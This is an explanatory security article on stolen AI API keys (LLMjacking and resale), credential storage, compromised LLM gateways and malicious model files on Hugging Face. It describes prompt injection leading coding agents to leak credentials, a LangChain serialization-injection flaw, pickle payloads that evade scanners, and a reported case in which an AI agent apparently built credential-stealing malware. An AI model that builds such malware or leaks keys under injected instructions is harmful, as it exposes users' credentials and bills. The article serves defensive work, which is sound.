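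OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin had earlier blamed a system message with unintended effects. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, found that the previous prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone. The prompt may have made the problem worse, but OpenAI later replaced the model, which suggests that editing the prompt didn't fully fix it.

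In 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, none of which altered the model's weights. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates.

| Change | Released | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept deleting it | 26 March | 10 April |
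| System prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April |

Only the last change edited the prompt's wording. A company that tracked wording alone would have had no record of the other two, which is a practical reason for the wider definition of a version. The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems in its own use and tests.

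The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic found the problem by running a wider set of tests with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one test showed a 3% drop. The retailer would need about 1,060 questions per version to detect a fall from 95% to 92%. Anthropic has since promised to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce quality.

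### Releasing in stages and catching unapproved edits

The retailer can begin by running the new version on copies of real questions without showing anyone the replies. It then gives the new version to 5% of customers, and to more if nothing goes wrong. It should keep each conversation on one version so that the rules don't change partway through.

A small first stage reveals severe failures quickly but takes longer to reveal modest ones. If the retailer handles 1,000 conversations a day, a 5% stage covers 50 of them. Detecting the fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% would take about 290 conversations on the new version, or six days, and staff would have to mark the replies. The number is lower than 430 because the customers still on the old version provide a large comparison group. Complaints and transfers to staff arrive sooner, but they measure annoyance better than accuracy, and customers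 have no reason to complain about a wrong answer that benefits them.

A rollback should restore the whole version. If the new prompt came with a new tool, restoring only the old wording could leave the model with a tool the prompt never mentions. The retailer can return to an earlier model snapshot only while the provider still runs it. Promises the assistant has already made still stand after a rollback, but staff can use the version hash stored with each reply to find the customers who received them.

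All of this assumes that edits go through the process, but the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's review. To catch a similar edit, the retailer can have a separate program hash the live configuration every minute and check that the hash matches an approved version. If it doesn't, the program alerts two people and restores the last approved version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also suggests canary cases, a few fixed questions that reveal a change in the model's characteristic behaviour. The retailer could run these hourly to look for changes on the provider's side, which its own hashes can't detect.

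Like the ticket records, the approved hashes must be out of an attacker's reach, so the list of hashes and the alert need a different login from the one used to edit prompts.

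## What can a thief do with a stolen model API key?

The retailer's hash checks would catch somebody editing the live prompt but not somebody copying the API key, because copying it changes nothing on the retailer's servers. The AI company checks that a key is valid, not who is using it, so it adds a stranger's requests to the retailer's bill.

### What the key opens

A key's scope is the set of things the provider lets its holder do. The narrowest useful key can only run models. A broader one may also give access to the owner's uploaded files, logs of earlier requests, or fine-tuned models on the provider's platform. An attacker with a valid key for Google's Gemini models could access uploaded files and cached data as well as run up charges, according to Leon's February 2026 post for the security firm Truffle Security, *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*.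 Auth0, which sells login software, warns that a stolen key also puts at risk any custom models, internal prompts or data pipelines tied to it.

The retailer's key should give a thief access to much less. The retailer keeps its sorting model, help pages and order records on its own systems, so a key that only runs the rented model would not expose them. Stealing this key still differs in important ways from stealing a database password.

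| | Database password | Model API key |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Often only inside the company's network | Usually from any computer on the internet |
| What a thief wants | The company's records | Computing that the company pays for |
| Cost to the owner of each use | Almost nothing | A price per token |
| After the owner replaces it | The thief keeps the copied records | The thief loses access, but the charges remain |

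A thief therefore doesn't need to be interested in the retailer itself. A small shop's customer list may be worth little, but its key gives access to the same models as a bank's key.

A key that was safe to publish can also later give a thief access to a model. For more than a decade, Google told developers that keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret, so developers put them in public web pages. If someone later enabled Gemini in the same project, the old key worked for Gemini too. Truffle Security scanned millions of websites and found 2,863 such keys. Google now detects and blocks leaked keys used to access Gemini, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*.

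### From a stolen key to a cheap subscription

In 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for running AI models on stolen credentials at the victim's expense. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Early operators spread their use over dozens or hundreds of keys to avoid notice. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes one service that held 55 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek alone. Customers of such services wanted sexual images, school essays, or a way around national bans on ChatGPT.

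By 2026 some operators were less careful. Google Threat Intelligence Group published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026 with Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins. The report draws on incidents that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific.

Some attackers collect API keys that developers have left in public code on GitHub. More often, they steal a credential for the cloud account where a company rents computers, storage and sometimes models, which may also let them create their own keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a group, called UNC6993 by Google, that also ran a fake sign-up page for LLM users. Visitors pasted in text that contained an active access token, a temporary proof that they had logged in, so the group did not need their password or the second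 check on their phone.

The attackers then test the key by sending a request that limits the model's answer to a single token, as Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains. A reply confirms that the key works, and the request costs too little to set off an alarm for unusual spending.

Intruders who get into a cloud account then try to extend their access. In one case they searched data tables for database credentials and administrator passwords. In another they created an account disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. Attackers also turned on AI services that had been switched off in several victims' accounts, so even a company that has never used AI can be billed for it. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one intruder signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements for premium models, then kept creating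 and deleting short-lived accounts to get around usage limits. The same intruder watched the victim's billing page to track the charges.

The last step is resale. Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers" and found that they are often different people from those who break in. A customer pays for a subscription and sends a question to the mixer's server, which forwards it to the real model with a stolen key and returns the answer. One mixer, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access to the most advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate plan. It announced several outages on Telegram, which Google thinks probably happened because victims had found the break-ins and revoked the keys.

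Google reasons that Jet Night could make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, because a seller can also cut its costs with free credits. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that charged 5% to 15% of the official price for Anthropic's models by pooling cloud accounts opened to collect such credits, including the $100 that Amazon gives new users of its model service. Google has much stronger evidence connecting Jet Night to a particular supplier of stolen keys and to a particular victim.

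### Half a million calls in under eight hours

That supplier made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. The calls left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or about $2 per call.

Two dollars is a lot for one call. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A question to the retailer's assistant, with 4,000 tokens of instructions and help pages and a 200-token reply, would cost two and a half cents. A $2 call could have 200,000 input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. The buyers were probably doing more than chatting, and may have been running coding agents, which send long files and histories with each request.

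The victim's loss was also far larger than the seller's likely gain, since a thief who pays nothing for tokens has no reason to limit their use. At $60 a month per subscriber, Jet Night would need about 16,700 subscribers to take in $1 million a month.

At this pace the bill grows by about $2,000 a minute. Even at this pace, it would have taken about 50 minutes to reach $100,000, though TechRadar writes that costs can reach six digits in six minutes. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes Google as reporting charges above $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. Checking the bill once a day is still far too slow, so hard spending limits matter more than alerts.

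These are the worst cases, and they come from companies that called in Mandiant, so they are weak evidence about the typical theft. Google sells cloud services and incident response, but its description of the trade has independent support. Techzine reports that Pillar Security set up decoy AI servers and, between December 2025 and January 2026, recorded 35,000 attack sessions from a chain of people who found, tested and resold access. Those attackers mostly looked for AI services left open to the internet, so they didn't always need a key.

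### How many keys leak

Nobody knows how many keys thieves have. The best available count is of keys that developers publish by accident. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for detecting leaked secrets, scans public GitHub commits for passwords, keys and similar strings. In the 2026 edition of *State of Secrets Sprawl*, it reported finding 1,275,105 new secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Of these, 113,000 were DeepSeek keys.

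GitGuardian benefits from alarming numbers, but its other figures put them in context. AI services accounted for about 4.5% of the 28.65 million new secrets it found. The total rose 34% while public commits rose 43%, so developers leaked slightly fewer secrets per commit than in 2024. AI secrets per commit, however, rose by roughly a quarter. Much of that increase must reflect the growing popularity of AI services. For example, DeepSeek released the models that made it famous around the start of 2025, and GitGuardian found about 23 times as many leaked DeepSeek keys as the year before.

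The 1.28 million figure includes keys that a mixer could not use, because GitGuardian's AI category covers services such as search tools and agent-building platforms as well as model providers. It counts only secrets in public GitHub commits, although GitGuardian also found that companies' internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. Finding a key in a commit does not show whether a thief used it, and some of the keys probably stopped working within minutes.

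GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools, and confirmed that only 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid. The rest may include expired keys, made-up examples and secrets that can't be tested automatically. Popular setup guides for these tools include instructions to paste keys directly into the file. About 14% of the secrets were database connection strings, which usually contain a password, so one file can expose a company to both kinds of theft in the table above.

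Keys that work tend to keep working for years. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2026.

GitGuardian's most quoted finding is that commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, against a baseline of 1.5% for all public commits. The baseline matches the total number of secrets divided by the total number of commits, so the rate seems to count secrets per hundred commits, and one commit with ten keys would count ten times. The comparison doesn't show that the agent caused the leaks. People often use coding agents to start new projects and connect outside services, which is when they paste keys into files, while the baseline includes corrected typos and other commits with no reason to contain a key. GitGuardian also cautions that developers decide what to accept and publish. A fair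 test would compare similar tasks by similar developers with and without the agent.

### OpenCode

Developers can lose a key without making a mistake. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent with a paid online service, Console, where a team can store its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Console makes requests on the team's behalf, so individual members never see the keys. This is sensible, but it puts many customers' keys in one place.

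On 17 October 2026 OpenCode announced that somebody had broken into an old system the night before, while the company was shutting it down. The keys of 1.4% of Console users may have leaked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. The company hasn't said how many people use Console, so outsiders can't calculate how many users that is. The roughly 13 million monthly users that OpenCode's founder claimed in July are users of the free program, which the breach didn't affect.

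OpenCode hasn't published a total for the losses either. The available figures come from users who posted their bills. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that one user lost $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, another lost more than $700 at OpenAI, and a third reported losing $1,700. Some saw the spending alerts before they heard from the company. These sums are much smaller than in the Jet Night case, though people with large losses may be the least likely to post them.

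OpenCode linked the breach to a "large scale distillation attack". Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one, which takes a huge number of answers and so gives an attacker a reason to want many keys. This explanation is a guess about motive, since reselling the access would have produced the same bills. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected on X to calling the theft of keys distillation at all, and asked how the volume of use related to training a model. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* includes his post and adds that OpenCode hasn't explained how the attackers got in or how it had stored the keys.

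### Who pays

Providers bill calls made with a stolen key as ordinary use (Infor.pl, *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, 2026), so the customer owes the money unless the provider decides otherwise. After the OpenCode breach, OpenAI refunded the credits its customers had lost.

In two days in February 2026, a thief used a stolen Gemini API key to run up $82,314 in charges. The key belonged to a firm of three developers in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services. Google's support staff cited "shared responsibility", the principle that the provider secures its own systems while customers look after their keys, and indicated that the charges would probably stand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The owner reported the theft to the FBI and was still hoping for a goodwill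 credit when the story came out.

Google has a point, because only the customer can keep the key out of public code, and refunding every loss would give customers less reason to do so. Google also has to run the models whoever sends the requests. The owner replies that Google could see a $180 customer spending tens of thousands and could have frozen the account until someone confirmed the spending. The provider is better placed to stop a theft once it has started, so the case for refunding at least the later charges seems strong. It would be stronger still if the firm's key was one of those Google had once told developers not to hide. Some Reddit users suspected that it was, but nobody has established this.

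Sudden spending is harder to judge at a company that has just adopted AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, told the Financial Times that companies are still working out how much AI they need, so a jump in use can look normal. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售 AI 模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版 3%* reports the interview and describes sellers who offer access at up to 97% off and replace a customer's login for free if the provider blocks it.

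### Lost service, exposed data and other people's crimes

A stolen key can interrupt the victim's service, and a refund doesn't restore it. Anthropic revoked the Claude keys that it thought the OpenCode attackers had, and Google suspended projects where it detected misuse. Both were right to, but any application that relied on those keys stopped working until its owner installed new ones. A thief can also use up the victim's quota, the amount of use the provider allows, as happened to a company whose access was resold through a service called newapi.pro. The victim's customers would then get error messages.

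If the attacker has a cloud credential, the victim's data may be the larger loss. An earlier Google report, from September 2026, describes an intruder who got in with a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed. At the victim's expense, the intruder switched on Google's AI services, rented powerful computers, and built a retrieval system that ran on the victim's own data. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes this case and warns that if criminals use a company's access against others, the company may be drawn indirectly into their crimes.

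If a thief used the retailer's key to produce phishing emails or malicious code, the provider's logs would show the retailer's account, so an investigator would start with the retailer. The retailer's staff could compare the replies they have on file with the provider's record of requests. Calls that match no stored reply probably came from somewhere else. A company that keeps no log of its own requests would find it much harder to show that someone else made the calls.

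People who buy the stolen access also take a risk, because the reseller forwards every prompt and can read it. An employee who buys a reseller's $60 plan to save money may be exposing the company's code to a criminal.

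## How should model credentials be stored, limited and replaced?

Resellers can use a stolen API key because it works for anyone who copies it, usually from any computer, until somebody switches it off. Suppose the retailer's programmers use a single key with no expiry date for the live assistant, for tests and on their own laptops. The retailer can leave fewer copies for a thief to find, limit what each copy can do, and eventually replace the key with credentials that expire within the hour.

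### Keeping the key off customers' devices

Anyone can read the code of a web page, so a chat window that called the AI company directly would expose its API key to every visitor. Anthropic's *Authentication*, a guide to its API, advises developers to call the model from their own server. The API refuses requests sent straight from a browser unless the developer adds a setting with "dangerous" in its name. An attacker can also unpack a mobile app and search its files for the key. For iPhone and Mac apps, Anthropic offers a method that puts no key in the app. Apple's App Attest service confirms that the app is genuine, and the device then receives a token that lasts an hour and can only send messages to a model.

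Keys don't belong in prompts, which customers may be able to read. They also don't belong in notebooks, the documents in which data scientists run code and keep its output, because a notebook saves any key typed into it and colleagues often share notebooks.

The browser should therefore send the customer's message to the retailer's server, which adds the system prompt and the key. This hides the key, but the retailer pays for the messages of anyone who writes to the server. Google has seen people manipulate support chatbots into doing other work, such as writing code, according to Help Net Security. The server should set the model, the system prompt and the maximum reply length, because an attacker can alter whatever the browser sends. It should also limit how many messages each customer can send per hour.

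### One key for each job

If the retailer uses a single key for everything, it can't separate the costs of testing and the live assistant on its bill, and it can't revoke a programmer's copy without interrupting customers' conversations. Separate keys solve both problems. The retailer might use the following set, with an illustrative price of two and a half cents a question.

| Key | Works from | Normal daily cost | Daily cap |
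|---|---|---|---|
| Live assistant | The production server | $75, for 3,000 questions | $200 |
| Release tests | The test server | About $22 on release days, for 860 replies | $50 |
| Prompt trials | The support team's office | $5 | $10 |

Anthropic recommends its newer type of key, which belongs either to a person or to a service account, an identity for a program. A personal key stops working when its owner leaves the organisation, so the live assistant shouldn't run on a programmer's own key. The older type belongs to a workspace, a division of the customer's account, and keeps working after its creator leaves, so a former employee with a copy could still use it.

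Customers can also restrict Anthropic keys to a list of internet addresses. A thief who copies the retailer's key to a computer outside that list can't use it from there, but an intruder on the retailer's own server still can. An expiry date limits the damage from an undetected leak, but it can't be changed later, and an expired key can't be reactivated. If nobody replaces a 30-day key in time, the retailer's assistant stops working.

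Old Google Maps keys that came to give access to Gemini show what happens without such limits. Leon traces the problem to the default setting, "Unrestricted", which made a new key valid for every service enabled in its project. Google used the same key format to identify websites publicly and to protect private data. A key that had been public on one of Google's own product websites since at least February 2023 also gave access to Gemini.

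Google first classified the behaviour as intended, then accepted it as a bug in December 2025 after seeing examples from its own sites. It planned to limit new AI Studio keys to Gemini by default, but was still working on the underlying fault in February 2026. Customers with old Google keys should check which services each key can reach, and preferably keep Gemini in a separate project. Restricting a key to one website's address gives little protection, because the sender of a request can fake that address.

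### Spending caps and spending alerts

An alert notifies the retailer that it has spent a certain amount, while a hard cap makes the provider refuse further requests. At the rate of the worst theft in the previous section, about $2,000 a minute, a thief would pass the $200 mark in six seconds. If the person on call took half an hour to read the alert and disable the key, the bill would be about $60,000. A cap would keep it near $200 if the provider counted charges as they arose.

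The provider has to enforce the spending cap. A cap on the retailer's server counts only requests that pass through that server, and a thief with the key would call the provider directly. A setting called a "budget" might only send emails, which the retailer can check by setting a one-dollar limit on a test key, spending the dollar, and seeing whether the next request fails. Prepaid credit without automatic top-up should have the same effect as a cap.

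A cap also lets a thief shut down the assistant by using up the day's allowance. A cap set well above normal use, with an alert at a lower threshold, gives staff some time to react. If each key has its own cap, a thief who steals the test server's key can't use up the live assistant's allowance.

A rate limit, which restricts requests or tokens per minute, slows a thief without stopping legitimate use. If the assistant never needs more than 42,000 tokens a minute, the retailer might ask for a limit of 100,000. At $25 per million output tokens, a thief who used the whole allowance for output would still spend $2.50 a minute, or $3,600 a day, so the retailer needs the cap as well.

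### Credentials that expire by themselves

These measures all limit how a long-lived secret can be used, while workload identity federation removes the need for one. The application proves its identity to the AI company and receives a short-lived token.

Suppose the retailer's server runs on Google's cloud. Each machine there has an assigned identity, and a program on the machine can ask Google for a signed statement of it. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* and the equivalent Anthropic guide describe much the same way to exchange that statement for an access token. An administrator first registers Google as a trusted issuer and writes a rule linking the machine's identity to a service account at the AI company. When the assistant starts, it requests the signed statement from Google and sends it to the AI company. The company checks the signature against Google's public keys and the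 details against the rule, then returns the token. The assistant repeats the exchange before the token expires. OpenAI tells customers on Google's cloud not to create or download a Google key for this purpose, because that would reintroduce a long-lived secret.

According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a token can last from one minute to 24 hours, with a default of one hour, and the setup wizard suggests ten minutes. A thief who copied a fresh ten-minute token could still spend about $20,000 at the worst recorded rate, or $120,000 with an hour-long one, so the cap is still necessary. By default, Anthropic's tokens have the same access as an ordinary workspace key, so they limit how long a thief has access but not what the thief can reach. OpenAI lets the administrator narrow a token's permissions.

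Federation makes the security of the AI account depend on the security of the cloud account. An intruder who takes over the server can keep requesting new tokens, and so can someone with a stolen cloud credential that lets them act as that machine. The thieves that Google studied usually got in with such credentials. Careless federation rules weaken security further. OpenAI's rules can accept any identity that begins with a given phrase, so a company that trusted all of its code projects would give tokens to anyone able to run jobs in one of them. OpenAI recommends exact matches and a separate identity for each application.

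An application that seems to have moved to federation may still be using its old API key. Anthropic's software uses a key left in the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, before it tries federation. The retailer should remove the key from the server, confirm that the assistant still works, and then delete the key at the provider.

### Gateways hold many keys in one place

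A company with many applications and several AI providers can route every request through a gateway instead of managing keys separately for each application and provider. The gateway is a server that holds the providers' keys and issues its own keys to the applications. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, gives applications one way to call more than 100 providers. An administrator can limit a LiteLLM key to certain models, set budgets, keep logs in one place, and revoke one application's key without affecting the others.

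An intruder in the gateway gets everything that passes through it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists the providers' keys, the gateway's master key, and the text of prompts and replies among what an intruder can get. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the value needed to decrypt them is on the same server. An intruder can also alter a model's replies before an application receives them.

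Obsidian, a security company, reported three flaws to LiteLLM in February 2026. When an ordinary user created a key, LiteLLM let the user choose which functions the key could reach. It also let users who could reach the function that changes roles make themselves administrators. The third flaw, CVE-2026-40217, was in a feature that lets administrators upload small programs to check requests. LiteLLM ran these programs in a restricted environment, but an attacker could escape it and run any code on the server.

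GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) notes that by default only someone with administrator credentials can reach the vulnerable function, but Google reported an attacker who used the flaw to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Obsidian's account probably explains how this was possible. In older versions an ordinary user could exploit the first flaw to reach the third, and code running on the server can read the master key. LiteLLM partly fixed the problem in February and finished fixing it in a release on 25 April.

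Attackers have also compromised LiteLLM's releases twice. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two tampered versions to PyPI, the public site for Python packages. The tampered versions searched the user's computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, and sent what they found to an address resembling LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. It puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but asks anyone who installed LiteLLM during a period of more than five hours that day to check whether they were affected. In August, Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive from the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The presence of a company's domain in the archive doesn't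 show that anyone used its keys.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's release process built, signed and published another malicious version. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have helped. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the application never loaded LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after taking the data, the attackers were testing whether stolen Amazon credentials let them run AI models.

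Companies that had set their systems to install an exact earlier version avoided both releases. In March the official container image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway and everything it needs, was safe because it used fixed versions of its parts. In October anyone who downloaded the image labeled "latest" or "main-stable" during the attack got the malicious build.

LiteLLM also had more ordinary faults. It fixed a SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys, and another bug could write customers' keys into its logs in readable form. None of this shows that LiteLLM is worse than its competitors, because popular projects attract more attackers and researchers, and LiteLLM publishes its failures in unusual detail. But the retailer has one provider and one live assistant, so a gateway would bring it few benefits and add another server to protect. A company that needs one should keep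 it off the public internet, limit who has administrator rights, and still set caps at the providers, since a thief who has the gateway's stored keys can bypass its budgets.

### Agents that can read the key

A coding agent can open files and run commands on its user's computer, so it can read any key the user can. GitGuardian examined data that malware called Shai-Hulud 2 had stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each on average. Most of the machines ran automatic software builds. An agent in such an environment can find a credential without breaking into anything, and a prompt injection in a web page or project file could cause it to include that credential in a message or web request.

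An application can also reveal secrets that its model never sees. The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability Exposes Secrets via Serialization Injection* (2025) describes another flaw in LangChain's programming toolkit. The toolkit adds a special label to objects it saves, but it did not check whether outside text contained the same label. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the model include the label in data accompanying its reply. When the application saved and reloaded the reply, LangChain treated that data as one of its own objects and could fill it in with secrets from environment variables. LangChain has since fixed the flaw and turned off the automatic loading of secrets.

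Moving a key from the prompt to an environment variable is not enough to protect it. Keeping the key in a separate program on another machine is safer. The agent sends that program a request without a credential, and the program checks the request, adds the key and forwards it. A tricked agent then has no key to reveal, but it can still misuse the connection, so the program should allow only the requests that the agent's task requires.

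Anthropic offers a way for agents to use a company's own systems without the company storing a credential in Claude. The agent identifies itself with a short-lived signed token, and the company's system decides what it may do.

Logs need the same care, because agents can copy credentials into text. While investigating the October attack, LiteLLM said it had seen Claude Code include a user's GitHub token in a response that the gateway could then have logged. It later found that its early account of the attack was partly wrong and traced the break-in to a different leak.

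### Detecting a leak and revoking the key

The retailer can look for leaks by scanning its code for keys and watching how each key is used. Warning signs include requests to a model the assistant never calls, requests from an unfamiliar address, and one-token requests like those thieves use to test keys. Scanning code won't find every leak, since about 28% of those GitGuardian counted began in places such as Slack messages and support tickets. Programs that follow up only on secrets they can confirm as working also miss 46% of the critical ones.

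When staff suspect a leak, they should disable the key before they investigate. Deleting it from the code isn't enough, because the key stays in the project's history and others may have copied it. Anthropic lets customers disable a key and later re-enable it, so a false alarm causes only a short outage. For a routine replacement, staff can create the new key, switch the assistant to it, and delete the old one only after requests with the new key succeed.

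Companies often fail to revoke old credentials. Of the secrets from 2022 that GitGuardian retested, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and that share fell by only a few points over the next year. At that pace, most would keep working for several more years. Replacing an old credential can break an application whose owner has left, which may be one reason people put it off.

The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that staff knew had been exposed. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which draws on the project's own analysis, someone published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the service and take a GitHub token that belonged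 to the organisation's owner and had access to every code project.

The attacker then obtained similar tokens for two engineers. LiteLLM had required an account locked to a particular device to approve each release, but that week it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. A token limited to the one task the service performed would have stopped the attacker much earlier. Testing the old master key with one request in May would also have done so, by showing that the key still worked.

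## What can be hidden in a downloaded model file?

The attacker who tampered with LiteLLM's October release started with a key published by mistake. An attacker can also publish a model with malicious code in it and wait for companies to download it. The retailer runs its sorting model on its own server, so any code that came with the model could read the credentials stored there.

A model on a hub is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file describing the model's structure, a chat template, and sometimes the publisher's own Python code for loading the model. GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, packs the weights, settings and template into a single file, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains.

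### Weights that run code on loading

Python has a built-in tool called pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, which a program carries out in order when it opens the file. An instruction can call almost any function on the computer. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building models, saved weights this way for years, so an attacker could add a malicious instruction to a weights file and the real weights would still load afterwards.

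Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models that had apparently been on the site for more than eight months. Each opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face's pickle scanner had not flagged them. Whoever made them had compressed the files in an unusual format and broken the series of instructions just after the malicious ones. The scanner reported an error at the break but no dangerous function, while Python would already have run the malicious instructions. The unusual compression also stopped PyTorch's normal loading function from opening the files, and the researchers who found them thought they looked like tests of a new method.

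Hugging Face improved the scanner, but a cruder attack got past the site's checks a year later. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a supposed copy of the Chinese model Qwen2 that contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file. It was downloaded 108 times in three days. Some of the site's scanners had found no issue and the rest had not finished.

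Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default refused to carry out such instructions. Avoiding pickle altogether is safer. Hugging Face developed a format called safetensors, which stores a list of names, sizes and positions, followed by the weights. The loading program copies the weights into memory and has no instructions to carry out. The format also leaves no room for extra data after the weights, according to threat analysts quoted in 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. But safetensors covers only the weights, so an attacker can still tamper with the other files in the model's folder.

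| Part of the download | What an attacker can do with it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights saved with pickle | Run code when a program loads them | Safetensors, or PyTorch's newer default |
| The publisher's loading code | Run code if the user allows it | Leaving the permission off |
| Configuration file | Run code through a flaw in the loading library | Updating the library |
| Chat template | Add instructions to the model's input, or run code on a badly protected server | Reading it; a sandbox stops only the code |
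| Data after the weights in a GGUF file | Store a program that something else must extract | Checking where the weights end |
| The numbers in the weights | Plant a backdoor through training | No file format helps |

### Loading code, and a setting that didn't always work

Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual tool for loading models, doesn't yet support the structure of some new ones, so their publishers supply Python code. The library runs this code only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". Turning it on gives a stranger's code the same access as the user's own programs.

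On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found a campaign built around this setting, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A new account had published a fake version of Meta's Llama model with hostile code in the loading code, two pickle files, and a chat template that tried to break out of its sandbox (the restricted environment in which the library runs it). The code collected the server's environment variables, where companies often keep API keys, and saved them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company watching for connections to unfamiliar addresses could easily miss this, because a server that downloads models contacts Hugging Face anyway.

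JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built the model. The agent tested it on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, which published the agent's own API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim other than the agent. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers, with their default settings, would have blocked all three routes in the first model, but a server that runs chat templates without a sandbox would still have been vulnerable to the third.

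A malicious Hugging Face repository found in 2026 imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the folder and run a script, so the attack didn't need a loading library. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and files of credentials, as HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer, a security company, reported it in May.

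The repository had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks both numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Nearly all the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Nobody knows how many real people downloaded the folder or ran the script on a Windows computer. The security company Pluto Security still cites the 244,000 downloads as proof that clumsy attacks find a huge audience.

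Pluto used that comparison to explain how serious a flaw it had found in Transformers itself was. Pluto Security's *unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* shows that one line in a model's configuration file could name a second repository, and the library would download Python code from there and run it, even with "trust_remote_code" off. Many companies had treated that setting as their main protection, so an engineer could follow the policy, load a normal-looking model and see no warning. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have helped, because the malicious line was in the configuration file.

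Pluto reported the Transformers flaw to Hugging Face in February. The fix came out on 4 March and the public explanation on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). People and automated systems downloaded the affected versions about 232 million times in the six months the flaw was live. That figure greatly overstates the exposure, because the attack also required an optional package for faster processing, which was downloaded about 1.7 million times in the same period. Pluto reasonably replies that this package is common on the powerful servers that hold the most valuable credentials. It also found that affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix. The release notes had only a one-line entry, which gave users little reason to update quickly.

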